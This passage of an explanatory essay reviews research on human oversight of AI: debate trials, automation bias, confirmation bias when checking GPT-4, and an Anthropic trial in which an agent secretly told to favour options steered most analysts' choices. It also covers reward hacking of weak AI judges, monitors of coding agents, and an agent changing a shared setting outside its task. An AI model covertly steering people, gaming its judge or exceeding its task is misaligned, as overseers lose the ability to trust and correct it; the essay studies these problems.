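The share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single advocate, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate because the debate group started lower. If the debate had only confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would still have risen to about 50%. Only the 7.6 points above that show movement towards the truth, and with roughly 100 people in each condition, they could be luck. Combining this group with people who read the same kind of debate before a group discussion gives better evidence, since 61.3% of the combined group were right.

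Almost two in five judges were still wrong. Confident judges did better, and 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right. Combining several judges' votes and giving more weight to the confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater could win through style. In their study, 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories they had not read. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. This figure may overstate the effect of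 an average trick, because the researchers kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and had not backfired with any of the others.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the honest side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two. The same gap could appear if the culprit was easier to identify in the first two stories.

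Averaged over both pairs of stories, the judges did little better than chance even though the debaters knew a text that the judges did not, so hidden information alone is not enough to make debate work well. The researchers had chosen stories in which the evidence supports competing readings, and had matched the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers most often thought guilty. A single quotation was therefore unlikely to settle the case in the way Mara's letter did. Judges who said they had relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who explained their choice. The judges who relied on physical evidence may simply have been more careful, but the result fits the idea that debate works best when it leads to a fact the judge can assess.

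### When the judge is another AI

Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expected AI models to judge most training debates by imitating people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weaker AI models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. According to Carro and colleagues, debate in these tests did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Accuracy could fall when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

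Carro and colleagues' own results with AI judges were just as uneven. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

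Sometimes most of the benefit of debate comes from hearing both sides, and the debaters' replies to each other add little. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with "double consultancy", in which the judge sees separate cases for the two answers. On easy questions, an AI judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with separate cases and 73.5% when it saw only one side. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%, so the replies may matter more when the question is hard.

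Debate can also make a weak AI judge harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a Gemini model learned to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. The Gemini model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes when it had no opponent, but the judge stayed accurate throughout training when a critic argued against the Gemini model. The researchers warn, however, that an unconstrained critic may learn to exploit the judge instead.

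### How often an audit meets the condition

Debate has helped most clearly when the debaters had information that was directly relevant to the answer and that the judge lacked but could check. This may be why Google DeepMind's one-round debate display did not help fact-checkers, who could search the web themselves.

Disputes in code review can often be narrowed to a fact that a person can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate over a large code change in which the reviewing AI claims that a function returns the wrong value. The AI that wrote the code defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, which relies on an outside software library, and the coding AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can look up the version number in a minute without understanding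 the rest of the change. Debates about an agent's actions could work the same way if both sides can quote from a complete log that neither can alter.

The condition fails when neither debater has found the fault. An AI arguing that a change is unsafe then has nothing specific to show, and the auditor may take its weak case as evidence that the change is sound. The condition also fails for many judgements about research, such as whether an experiment is worth running or whether a safety method will still work on a stronger model. These may depend on an AI's general sense of what tends to work, which it cannot quote. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) warns that even a full argument may be too long or too sophisticated for a human judge to follow. The paper proposes that the models work together to resolve their disagreement before the judge verifies the result,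 but this could remove the incentive to expose an error that both models are inclined to leave alone.

Audits also differ from these trials in how often each side is right. In the trials, judges chose between a true and a false answer and had no reason to favour either in advance. In an audit where 1% of code changes are faulty, the AI assigned to argue "faulty" is wrong 99% of the time. Suppose judges were right in 84% of debates, as in the trial by Michael and colleagues, and were equally accurate on faulty and sound changes. Out of 10,000 changes, they would catch 84 of the 100 faulty ones but also reject 1,584 sound ones, so only about 5% of the rejected changes would be faulty. Judges who knew that faults were rare would probably demand stronger evidence before rejecting a change, and would then miss more of the faulty ones. An organisation could instead use debate only for changes that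 another check has flagged, but debate could not then catch any faults that check had missed.

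## Why auditors accept wrong answers from AI

Suppose the assistant summarizes the new login code and writes that an account locks after five failed passwords, but the counter actually resets whenever someone reloads the page. The engineer reads the summary, spends ten minutes checking the code and approves the change.

Anchoring could explain this. The engineer starts from the assistant's answer because they see it first, and adjusts it too little. Confirmation bias could also explain it, since people look for evidence that fits what they already believe and give it too much weight. The engineer finds the counter, finds the limit of five, sees a test pass, and takes each as a sign that the summary is right. Or the engineer may trust this summary because the last forty were accurate. The remedy depends on the cause. Reading the code before the summary should weaken anchoring, but it won't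 change a belief that the summaries are nearly always right.

All of these can contribute to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output and disregard evidence against it. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the two types of error it leads to in clinical work. A person makes an error of commission by following bad advice despite having information that contradicts it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system did not prompt them to.

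The engineer who believed the claim about locked accounts made an error of commission. Approving a change because the assistant's list left out a serious fault would be an error of omission. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making* describes a study of doctors who read mammograms with a computer aid. When the aid missed an irregularity, a significant number of them took no action, and with ambiguous images they treated the lack of a prompt as reassurance. For commission errors, *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. It also quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have.

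### An early success and a possible explanation

People can sometimes get good results from an unreliable assistant. In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with a fallible language model. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension. On both, people with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, for example by asking for specific facts before asking for the answer, and Bowman and colleagues thought this had helped.

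In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the factual questions, people who ended up right had sent the model fewer messages on average than those who ended up wrong (4.5 versus 5.6). In a replication by Bowman's team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who restarted the conversation, which is one way to test whether a model gives consistent answers, were also right less often. These results are hard to reconcile with successful cross-examination.

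Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants followed a simpler rule: answer the question yourself if you know the answer, and otherwise accept the model's. If *k* is the share of questions whose answer the person knows, and *m* is the model's accuracy on those questions, then:

gain over the model alone = *k*(1 − *m*)

Suppose a person answers the 20% of questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest. If the model would get 70% of that 20% right on its own, the person adds six percentage points to its accuracy. If a later model would get 95% of them right, the same person adds only one point, and once the model knows everything the person knows, they add nothing. This rule can beat both the person and the model without anyone having to recognise a bad argument, but overseeing more capable systems will require that skill.

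The evidence for this explanation is indirect. People probably talk longer about questions they find hard, whatever strategy they use, and the number of messages does not show what they knew beforehand. The reading-comprehension data showed no such pattern, so something else must explain the gain there. Human knowledge that the model lacked probably accounts for only part of the original success.

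### Research that strengthened wrong beliefs

To limit the role of prior knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment on subjects few people know well: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and an invented language called Lojban. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions, each with two possible answers. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then revised their estimates. They knew the model was usually right but not always. It had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly. The instructions to participants also included the cross-examination techniques from the earlier study.

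Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, but people would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers.

People did resist wrong answers somewhat. On average, the conversation would have moved someone who began undecided to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right, and 69% when it was wrong. People correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. But in 20 of those cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the person chose the right answer by mistake, used an outside source, already knew the answer or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, about one in five of the 192, people seem to have caught the error by getting the model to contradict itself or by piecing together what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against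 a model that is good at deceiving.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. Sekwenz and colleagues found that showing arguments for both sides had a similar advantage over a single recommendation when people reported illegal posts.

The second experiment gave people web access and much more time, about 20 minutes of research per question. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. Everyone saw a reasoned answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions for what to look up to check its answer, so the same model was both the assistant and the system being audited. Participants gave a probability before seeing the answer, after reading it and again after their research.

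The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not. After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were no more accurate than someone who copied GPT-4's answer every time.

When GPT-4 was wrong, people became more confident in its answer after researching it. This happened even among the 39 people in a later wave who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues see this as confirmation bias. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one participants verified may have made them more confident in the conclusion.

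If people had found informative evidence and weighed it fairly, their confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen on average. But GPT-4 may have gone wrong on the questions where the most accessible sources are misleading. Those sources could also mislead an unbiased reader, so bias may be only part of the explanation.

Only ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and the researchers had not assigned them at random. Their accuracy averaged 73% and ranged from 50% to 90%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, but ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers made those 106 less accurate.

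Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit, but they are cautious about that result. They tested two simple forms of help, and only on questions with two possible answers. In the first experiment, people spent a median of about seven minutes per question and could not consult outside sources. The freelancers may also have varied in how hard they tried. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research suggestions were likely to give a non-expert useful guidance, so better suggestions might have worked.

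They also point to a gap in the evidence for debate. In the trials by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues, the single advocate argued for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary assistant argues for its own answer, which is usually right, so it is much harder for debate to outperform. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had outperformed such an assistant.

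A model's answer may influence auditors before the audit begins. If they are assessing whether a capable model is truthful about its own goals, they can guess its answer, and its competence at other tasks may incline them to believe that answer without having read it.

### Trust that starts high

To study how an AI assistant's earlier answers affect people's trust in it, researchers have to control how many of those answers were right. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%. Since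 every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of their deference came from seeing them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied how often the assistant was right. In each of four experiments, people first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Participants did not know that the researchers had told the AI which answer to argue for. In the first four discussions, the AI was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's original answer.

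The table shows the share of participants who adopted the AI's answer to the fifth question. "Feedback" means participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

| | AI right on the first four | AI wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure of their answer, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct, feedback | 67% | 21% |
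| Confident and correct, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The figures for people who were unsure come from two experiments, with 123 and 128 students. Those for confident people come from a third experiment, with 420 students, which assigned feedback at random. Its fifth question was the one that each person had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, so anyone who switched answers on it gave up a correct one.

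Without feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference to how persuasive it was. Even after being wrong four times in a row, it persuaded 48% of confident people to abandon a correct answer. Much of its influence came from its arguments. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line statement of the AI's answer. Across all conditions, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with it.

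With feedback, people became warier of an AI that kept giving wrong answers. Yet 61% of those who were unsure of their own answer still adopted the AI's after learning that it had been wrong four times. On average, that group rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7.

People also noticed errors without becoming more suspicious of the AI. During the first four conversations in the third experiment, when people without feedback initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was right but only 48% if it was wrong. They evidently resisted many false claims, but this did not make them less likely to follow the AI on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. Similarly, an engineer might reject three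 bad findings from an assistant and still fully trust the fourth, unless a failed test or an outage shows who was right.

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it rather than gain it. Their fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. When people disagreed with the adviser on the first question, GPT-5 changed their minds 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 50% of the time.

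However, trust may also grow. Among confident people who had seen the AI answer correctly four times, 67% then accepted a wrong answer from it if they had received feedback, compared with 38% if they had not. Confirmation that the AI had been right seems to have made them more likely to accept its error. An auditor's usual situation is probably closer to this than to a long run of errors, because a good assistant may be right for months before it makes a serious mistake.

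Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% confident in their own answer, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When people were 50% confident, the difference was only about one point. An auditor who needs help because the work is unfamiliar will often be closer to 50% confident.

People also couldn't tell whether the AI was making honest errors or following instructions to mislead them. After four wrong answers in the first experiment, they gave honest error an average rating of 5.7 out of 7 and instructed deception, the true explanation, 5.9. An auditor might likewise report a bug when they should suspect that the assistant is working against them.

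These conversations were short and took place in one session, and participants got no reward for accuracy. Every question had a right answer, unlike many of the judgements auditors make. An assistant that is always wrong is much worse than any that an auditor would knowingly use, but that should have made its errors easier to notice.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common remedy for over-reliance is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, as Tufano and colleagues recommend for code review. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other designs that make people think before accepting AI advice. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's recommendation and an explanation.

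In the experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Jones and colleagues, everyone gave an initial judgement before hearing from the AI, and many still accepted wrong answers. These experiments can't show whether judging first helped, because they had no group that saw the AI's answer first.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparison with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each physician classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The others classified the recording first and could revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. The researchers told the physicians that the AI was 96% accurate, but lowered its accuracy in steps, from 90% on the first ten recordings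 to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten, where the AI was always wrong. Since there were only two possible verdicts, they overrode the AI on 58% of those last verdicts and agreed with it on the other 42%. They would have made some of those mistakes anyway. Still, once the AI's reliability had dropped, they did worse with its advice than the group that decided first had done on its own.

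Deciding before seeing the recommendation brought no benefit. On the last ten recordings, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance, so it does not show that deciding first makes physicians less accurate.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes in the system. Physicians who decided first became less confident in their initial verdicts as the experiment went on, although those verdicts did not become less accurate. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the system.

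If the advertised figure had still been true, giving way would have made sense. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right:

only the physician is right: 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03

only the AI is right: 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.24

The AI would be right in eight out of nine disagreements, however carefully the physician had listened first. Deciding first encourages independent thought, but physicians still wouldn't know that the 96% figure is out of date. They needed to know which recommendations were wrong, and the order of the tasks didn't help them find out.

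Saving people's first verdicts could still help an organisation spot the problem. With the same numbers, the physician and the AI should disagree on 27% of recordings, rising to 75% if the AI starts getting everything wrong. One person working through a queue may not notice that jump, but a hospital or developer comparing the verdicts could. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect a malfunction.

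In the trial, the AI always got worse in the same order, so fatigue could have contributed to the decline, although the accuracy of first verdicts held steady. On the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so the results for those recordings reflect more than the AI's bad advice.

### When the direction of the error matters

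How much people defer to AI depends on what it recommends. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The proposed mark was always wrong. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting. The fair mark was 8 in some cases, so the proposed mark was too harsh, and 2 in others, so it was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI grader.

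When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.59 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from an AI, and 1.39 points if they thought it came from a colleague. A regression put the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%, which is more than the 0.20-point difference between those averages. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no measurable difference. If the same held in auditing, an AI label would make people more likely to accept unfair criticism of sound work, but no more likely to approve faulty work.

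Teachers generally rated the AI grader less favourably than the colleague, so a general admiration for AI does not explain the label's effect. Those who thought the AI capable and responsible tended to change its harsh marks less. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

Even when teachers believed that a colleague had proposed the harsh mark, they closed only about half of the three-point gap on average. This is consistent with anchoring and suggests that much of the mark's influence comes from seeing any proposed mark, whoever proposed it. We can't tell how large that influence is, because the experiment had no group that marked the work without a proposal.

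People can also give AI too little weight. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants adjusted their judgements less than the AI's predictions warranted, largely because they overestimated how precise their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An auditor can therefore undervalue an assistant's advice and still check the work less carefully because of it.

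## How an assistant can steer a judgement without saying anything false

Many audit questions have no single correct answer, unlike a fair mark, which a teacher can work out by counting correct answers, or a heart sound, which is either normal or abnormal. Suppose an AI agent is told to fix a failing test and does so, but also changes a setting in a shared configuration file. One careful auditor might call the extra change sensible and another might call it overreach, and neither would be making a factual mistake.

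The assistant might write in its summary that "the agent also corrected the setting that caused the failure" or that "the agent also changed a shared setting outside its task". Both are true, but the second makes a rejection more likely. The assistant could also influence the verdict in ways a fact-check would miss by recommending one, or by showing the passing test first and the company's rule on shared files last.

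An assistant can also use these methods to help the auditor. An auditor who has to judge a hundred such changes needs to know which facts matter, and if the company forbids changes outside the task, the second wording is the better summary. The assistant can't avoid influencing the auditor, because it has to choose a wording for every summary and an order for every list.

When experts hand work to an AI agent, people usually assume that the experts still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Testing that assumption requires a different kind of experiment. If options A and B are both defensible, there are no errors to count and so no correction rate. But researchers can choose at random which option the agent favours, and measure how far people's choices move:

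effect of the lean = Pr(person chooses A | agent favours A) − Pr(person chooses A | agent favours B)

The effect is 0 if people ignore the agent's preference and 1 if they always follow it.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran this experiment at Anthropic and published it as *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in October 2026. They had 50 professional analysts use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for a task that took about an hour. The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service. About 40% of its members had enrolled, and the board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or close it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but had not defined productivity.

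That omission could decide the result. Suppose farms that take the advice grow 5% more per hectare but spend 3% more to do it. Their yield per hectare passes the board's threshold, but their yield per unit of cost rises by only about 2%. The analysts faced four choices of this kind, and each could move the estimate by several percentage points.

For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden instruction told the agent to raise that option at the right moment and make the best case the data allowed. The agent was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change sides if the evidence clearly favoured the other option. However, it presented the assigned preference as its own view, and none of the participants suspected this.

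The following breakdown comes from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | The two options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or current levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
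| Farms covered | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

Overall, people chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The effect of the lean was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). These figures are consistent if the lean decided 72% of the choices and the other 28% would have been the same whichever option the agent favoured. Half of that 28% would have matched the agent's option by chance, adding 14 points to make 86%.

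In 77% of decisions, the agent spoke before the participant had declared a position, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute its influence to "making the case for only one option".

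In 38 cases, though, participants had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. They changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent over 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short line.

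The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of participants recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed the extension. The estimated effect of 17 points could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). There was also no clear evidence that the agent led people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate (23 points, *p* = 0.110).

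But by that stage the agent had already shaped the estimate. Predictions based only on the four earlier coin flips would have been right for 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of at most 50 recommendations, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The mechanism is still plausible, because the recommendation mostly followed from whether the estimate was above or below the board's threshold.

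Herdagdelen and colleagues publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late leaves room to choose the tests that look best, but that is an implausible explanation for a 72-point effect of a coin flip. The plan also committed the researchers to the two tests that came out inconclusive.

A bigger uncertainty is how much an ordinary agent would influence people's judgement. The agent in this trial was instructed to argue for a side, and the trial used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. People who know a field well may have firmer views about what to measure. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change the effect within the trial, but 50 people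 are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Borrowed reasons

After the task, participants explained each choice in a questionnaire, without access to their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. About 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

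The 15% is limited evidence because the questionnaire asked why people had chosen one option over the other, and someone persuaded by a good argument will naturally give that argument as the reason. People who didn't mention where the argument came from were not necessarily denying its source. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

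The result still casts doubt on written justifications as evidence of independent thought. An auditor who weighed both options and an auditor who accepted the first suggestion could write the same justification. Stated confidence would not distinguish them either, since participants who followed the agent on all four choices rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, compared with 73 for those who departed from it at least once.

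People gave similarly misleading accounts in an older experiment without AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which researchers changed the listing prices of houses and asked students and estate agents to value the houses. The listing price swayed the estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as much as it swayed the students. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

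### Was it a mistake to follow?

The analysts have a reasonable defence. They had no special knowledge of farming, and an agent that seemed competent gave them a good argument for one of two sound options. Following the agent was not over-reliance, because neither choice would have been an error.

The analysts who used the agent may also have done better work than they would have alone. Another 11 analysts completed the task without AI, and six of them made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The difference in errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or working habits. The comparison is therefore some evidence that the agent prevented errors, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many.

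An organisation that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence might get more varied judgements but also more broken analyses. The loss from keeping the agent is harder to see in any single report. If a board asks an analyst for an independent opinion and the analyst adopts the agent's preferences, the board gets the agent's opinion with the analyst's signature on it. KIberblick reports that the researchers expect such signatures to become weaker evidence of independent judgement.

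The loss grows when many people use the same model. In the trial, the agent steered different analysts in different directions, chosen by coin flip. In ordinary use, it would steer most users in the same direction, because an agent without an assigned preference picked the same five options in 91% of test runs.

Suppose ten auditors independently judge a question on which competent people split evenly. The chance that at least eight of them agree is about 11%, so a reader might fairly take such a majority as a sign that the evidence favours one side. If all ten use an assistant with the same preference, and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 85%. A reader could then infer almost nothing about the evidence from the majority. The 86% comes from an agent instructed to advocate, so the real figure may be lower, but even a weaker shared influence would inflate agreement.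 IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus and of damage to the independence of AI safety reviews.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) point out in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that independent teams testing the same hypothesis on the same data regularly reach conflicting conclusions, because published results depend on choices that researchers seldom spell out. Such disagreement is useful because readers at least learn from it that the conclusion is sensitive to those choices.

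Coding agents have habits in how they make judgement calls, such as which library to use. In a study of the tools Claude Code recommends, Amplifying found 23 mentions of Redux, a library for managing data in web applications. The agent listed Redux as an alternative only twice and never made it the first choice. That may be good advice, though Amplifying says it cannot separate a tool's quality from how often it appears in training data. But a team that sees many projects avoid Redux may conclude that many engineers considered and rejected it.

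An assistant may also have been given a preference deliberately. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that companies could write their values into the standing instructions of every agent their staff use. Employees would still be formally free to decide, but their decisions would shift in the same direction. Lasser sees possible benefits if the instructions are public, but also a risk of a decision "monoculture" that fails all at once. A preference could also come from training, possibly training on human approval, and would then be harder to inspect than one written in an instruction.

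Standing instructions may not always work that way. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents prompted with an anti-immigration belief barely changed their estimates of how immigration affects social policy, whereas human researchers' estimates shifted in the direction of their own beliefs. The Anthropic trial told an agent to argue for a particular method, which is evidently different from telling it what to believe.

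### Reading the agent's account before its work

The analysts at the fictional cooperative could question the agent as they worked, but a code reviewer often sees the agent's reasoning only in the description attached to a finished change. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reported that this description may compromise the review. The article is based on *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026).

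The paper applies methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer whose staff use coding agents. The researchers used one of these methods to look for dangers that can arise even when every part of a system works as designed, and identified a hazard they call rationale-anchored review. The agent's code and its explanation reach the reviewer together. The reviewer reads the explanation before the code or alongside it, then checks whether the code does what the agent intended, when they should be checking whether the code is any good.

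Carlucci and colleagues say that anchoring affects even careful reviewers and is not a result of haste. In the login example, the assistant might explain that the change "simplifies session handling by keeping users signed in for thirty days". A reviewer can carefully confirm that sessions last thirty days without asking whether they should.

The reviewer may have little else to go on. The automated monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI describe review an agent's session after it ends, so a warning can arrive when the change is already in use. The developer who worked with the agent and submitted the change has endorsed it, but probably after reading the same explanation, so both people's approval may rest on one account. The monitoring results also reach people as summaries. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic read roughly thirty a week from the company's monitoring of internal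 coding agents.

The problem could build up over time. An agent's code, tests and documentation become part of the codebase. The agent then reads that codebase as context for its next task, and reviewers use it to judge what is normal. If the agent tends to favour long sessions, later tests may count long sessions as correct. Carlucci and colleagues call this codebase saturation.

All of this is a hypothesis about what could go wrong. The researchers worked from public documents, did not observe any reviewers, and say that only developers have the data to show how severe the anchoring is. They also used a language model to suggest some of the hazards. The Anthropic trial makes the hypothesis more plausible, but it did not vary whether people saw the agent's argument before or after the work, so it cannot separate the effect of reading the argument first from that of reading it at all.

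A developer could test this with little extra work by withholding the explanation from a random half of its reviewers until they had written their first comments. Those reviewers would still need the original request, because nobody can judge a change without knowing its purpose. If they questioned more of the agent's design choices than the other reviewers did, anchoring would be a likely cause.

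### What might reduce the influence

KIberblick suggests that people write down which option they favour before they prompt the agent. The Anthropic trial modestly supports this. When participants had stated a view first, the agent's preference moved their choice by 53 points, compared with 72 points across all decisions. But these participants volunteered their views, and people who do that probably hold them more firmly. On questions with a right answer, deciding first has had mixed results.

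Even if an early note doesn't stop an auditor from changing their mind, it leaves evidence of the change, so a second auditor can ask what caused it.

It is probably best to keep the note where the assistant cannot read it. IT之家 reports that the researchers propose having agents ask for the user's position before giving their own, but an agent that knows the position may adapt to it. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) warns that assistants can adopt a user's way of seeing a question and play down inconvenient evidence. It cites a study of two weeks of interactions from 38 people, in which models often agreed more with users when given context about them. The effect varied, and one of the five models showed no significant change. An auditor who tells the assistant their view first could therefore avoid being steered by its preference but have their own view repeated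 back to them.

The researchers also suggest that agents present the best case for each option. This addresses the one-sidedness that seems to have caused most of the effect in the trial, and a similar display helped people resist wrong suggestions in the legal experiment by Sekwenz and colleagues. No one has yet tested it on the cooperative's choices, and an agent can still favour one option by giving it the better argument.

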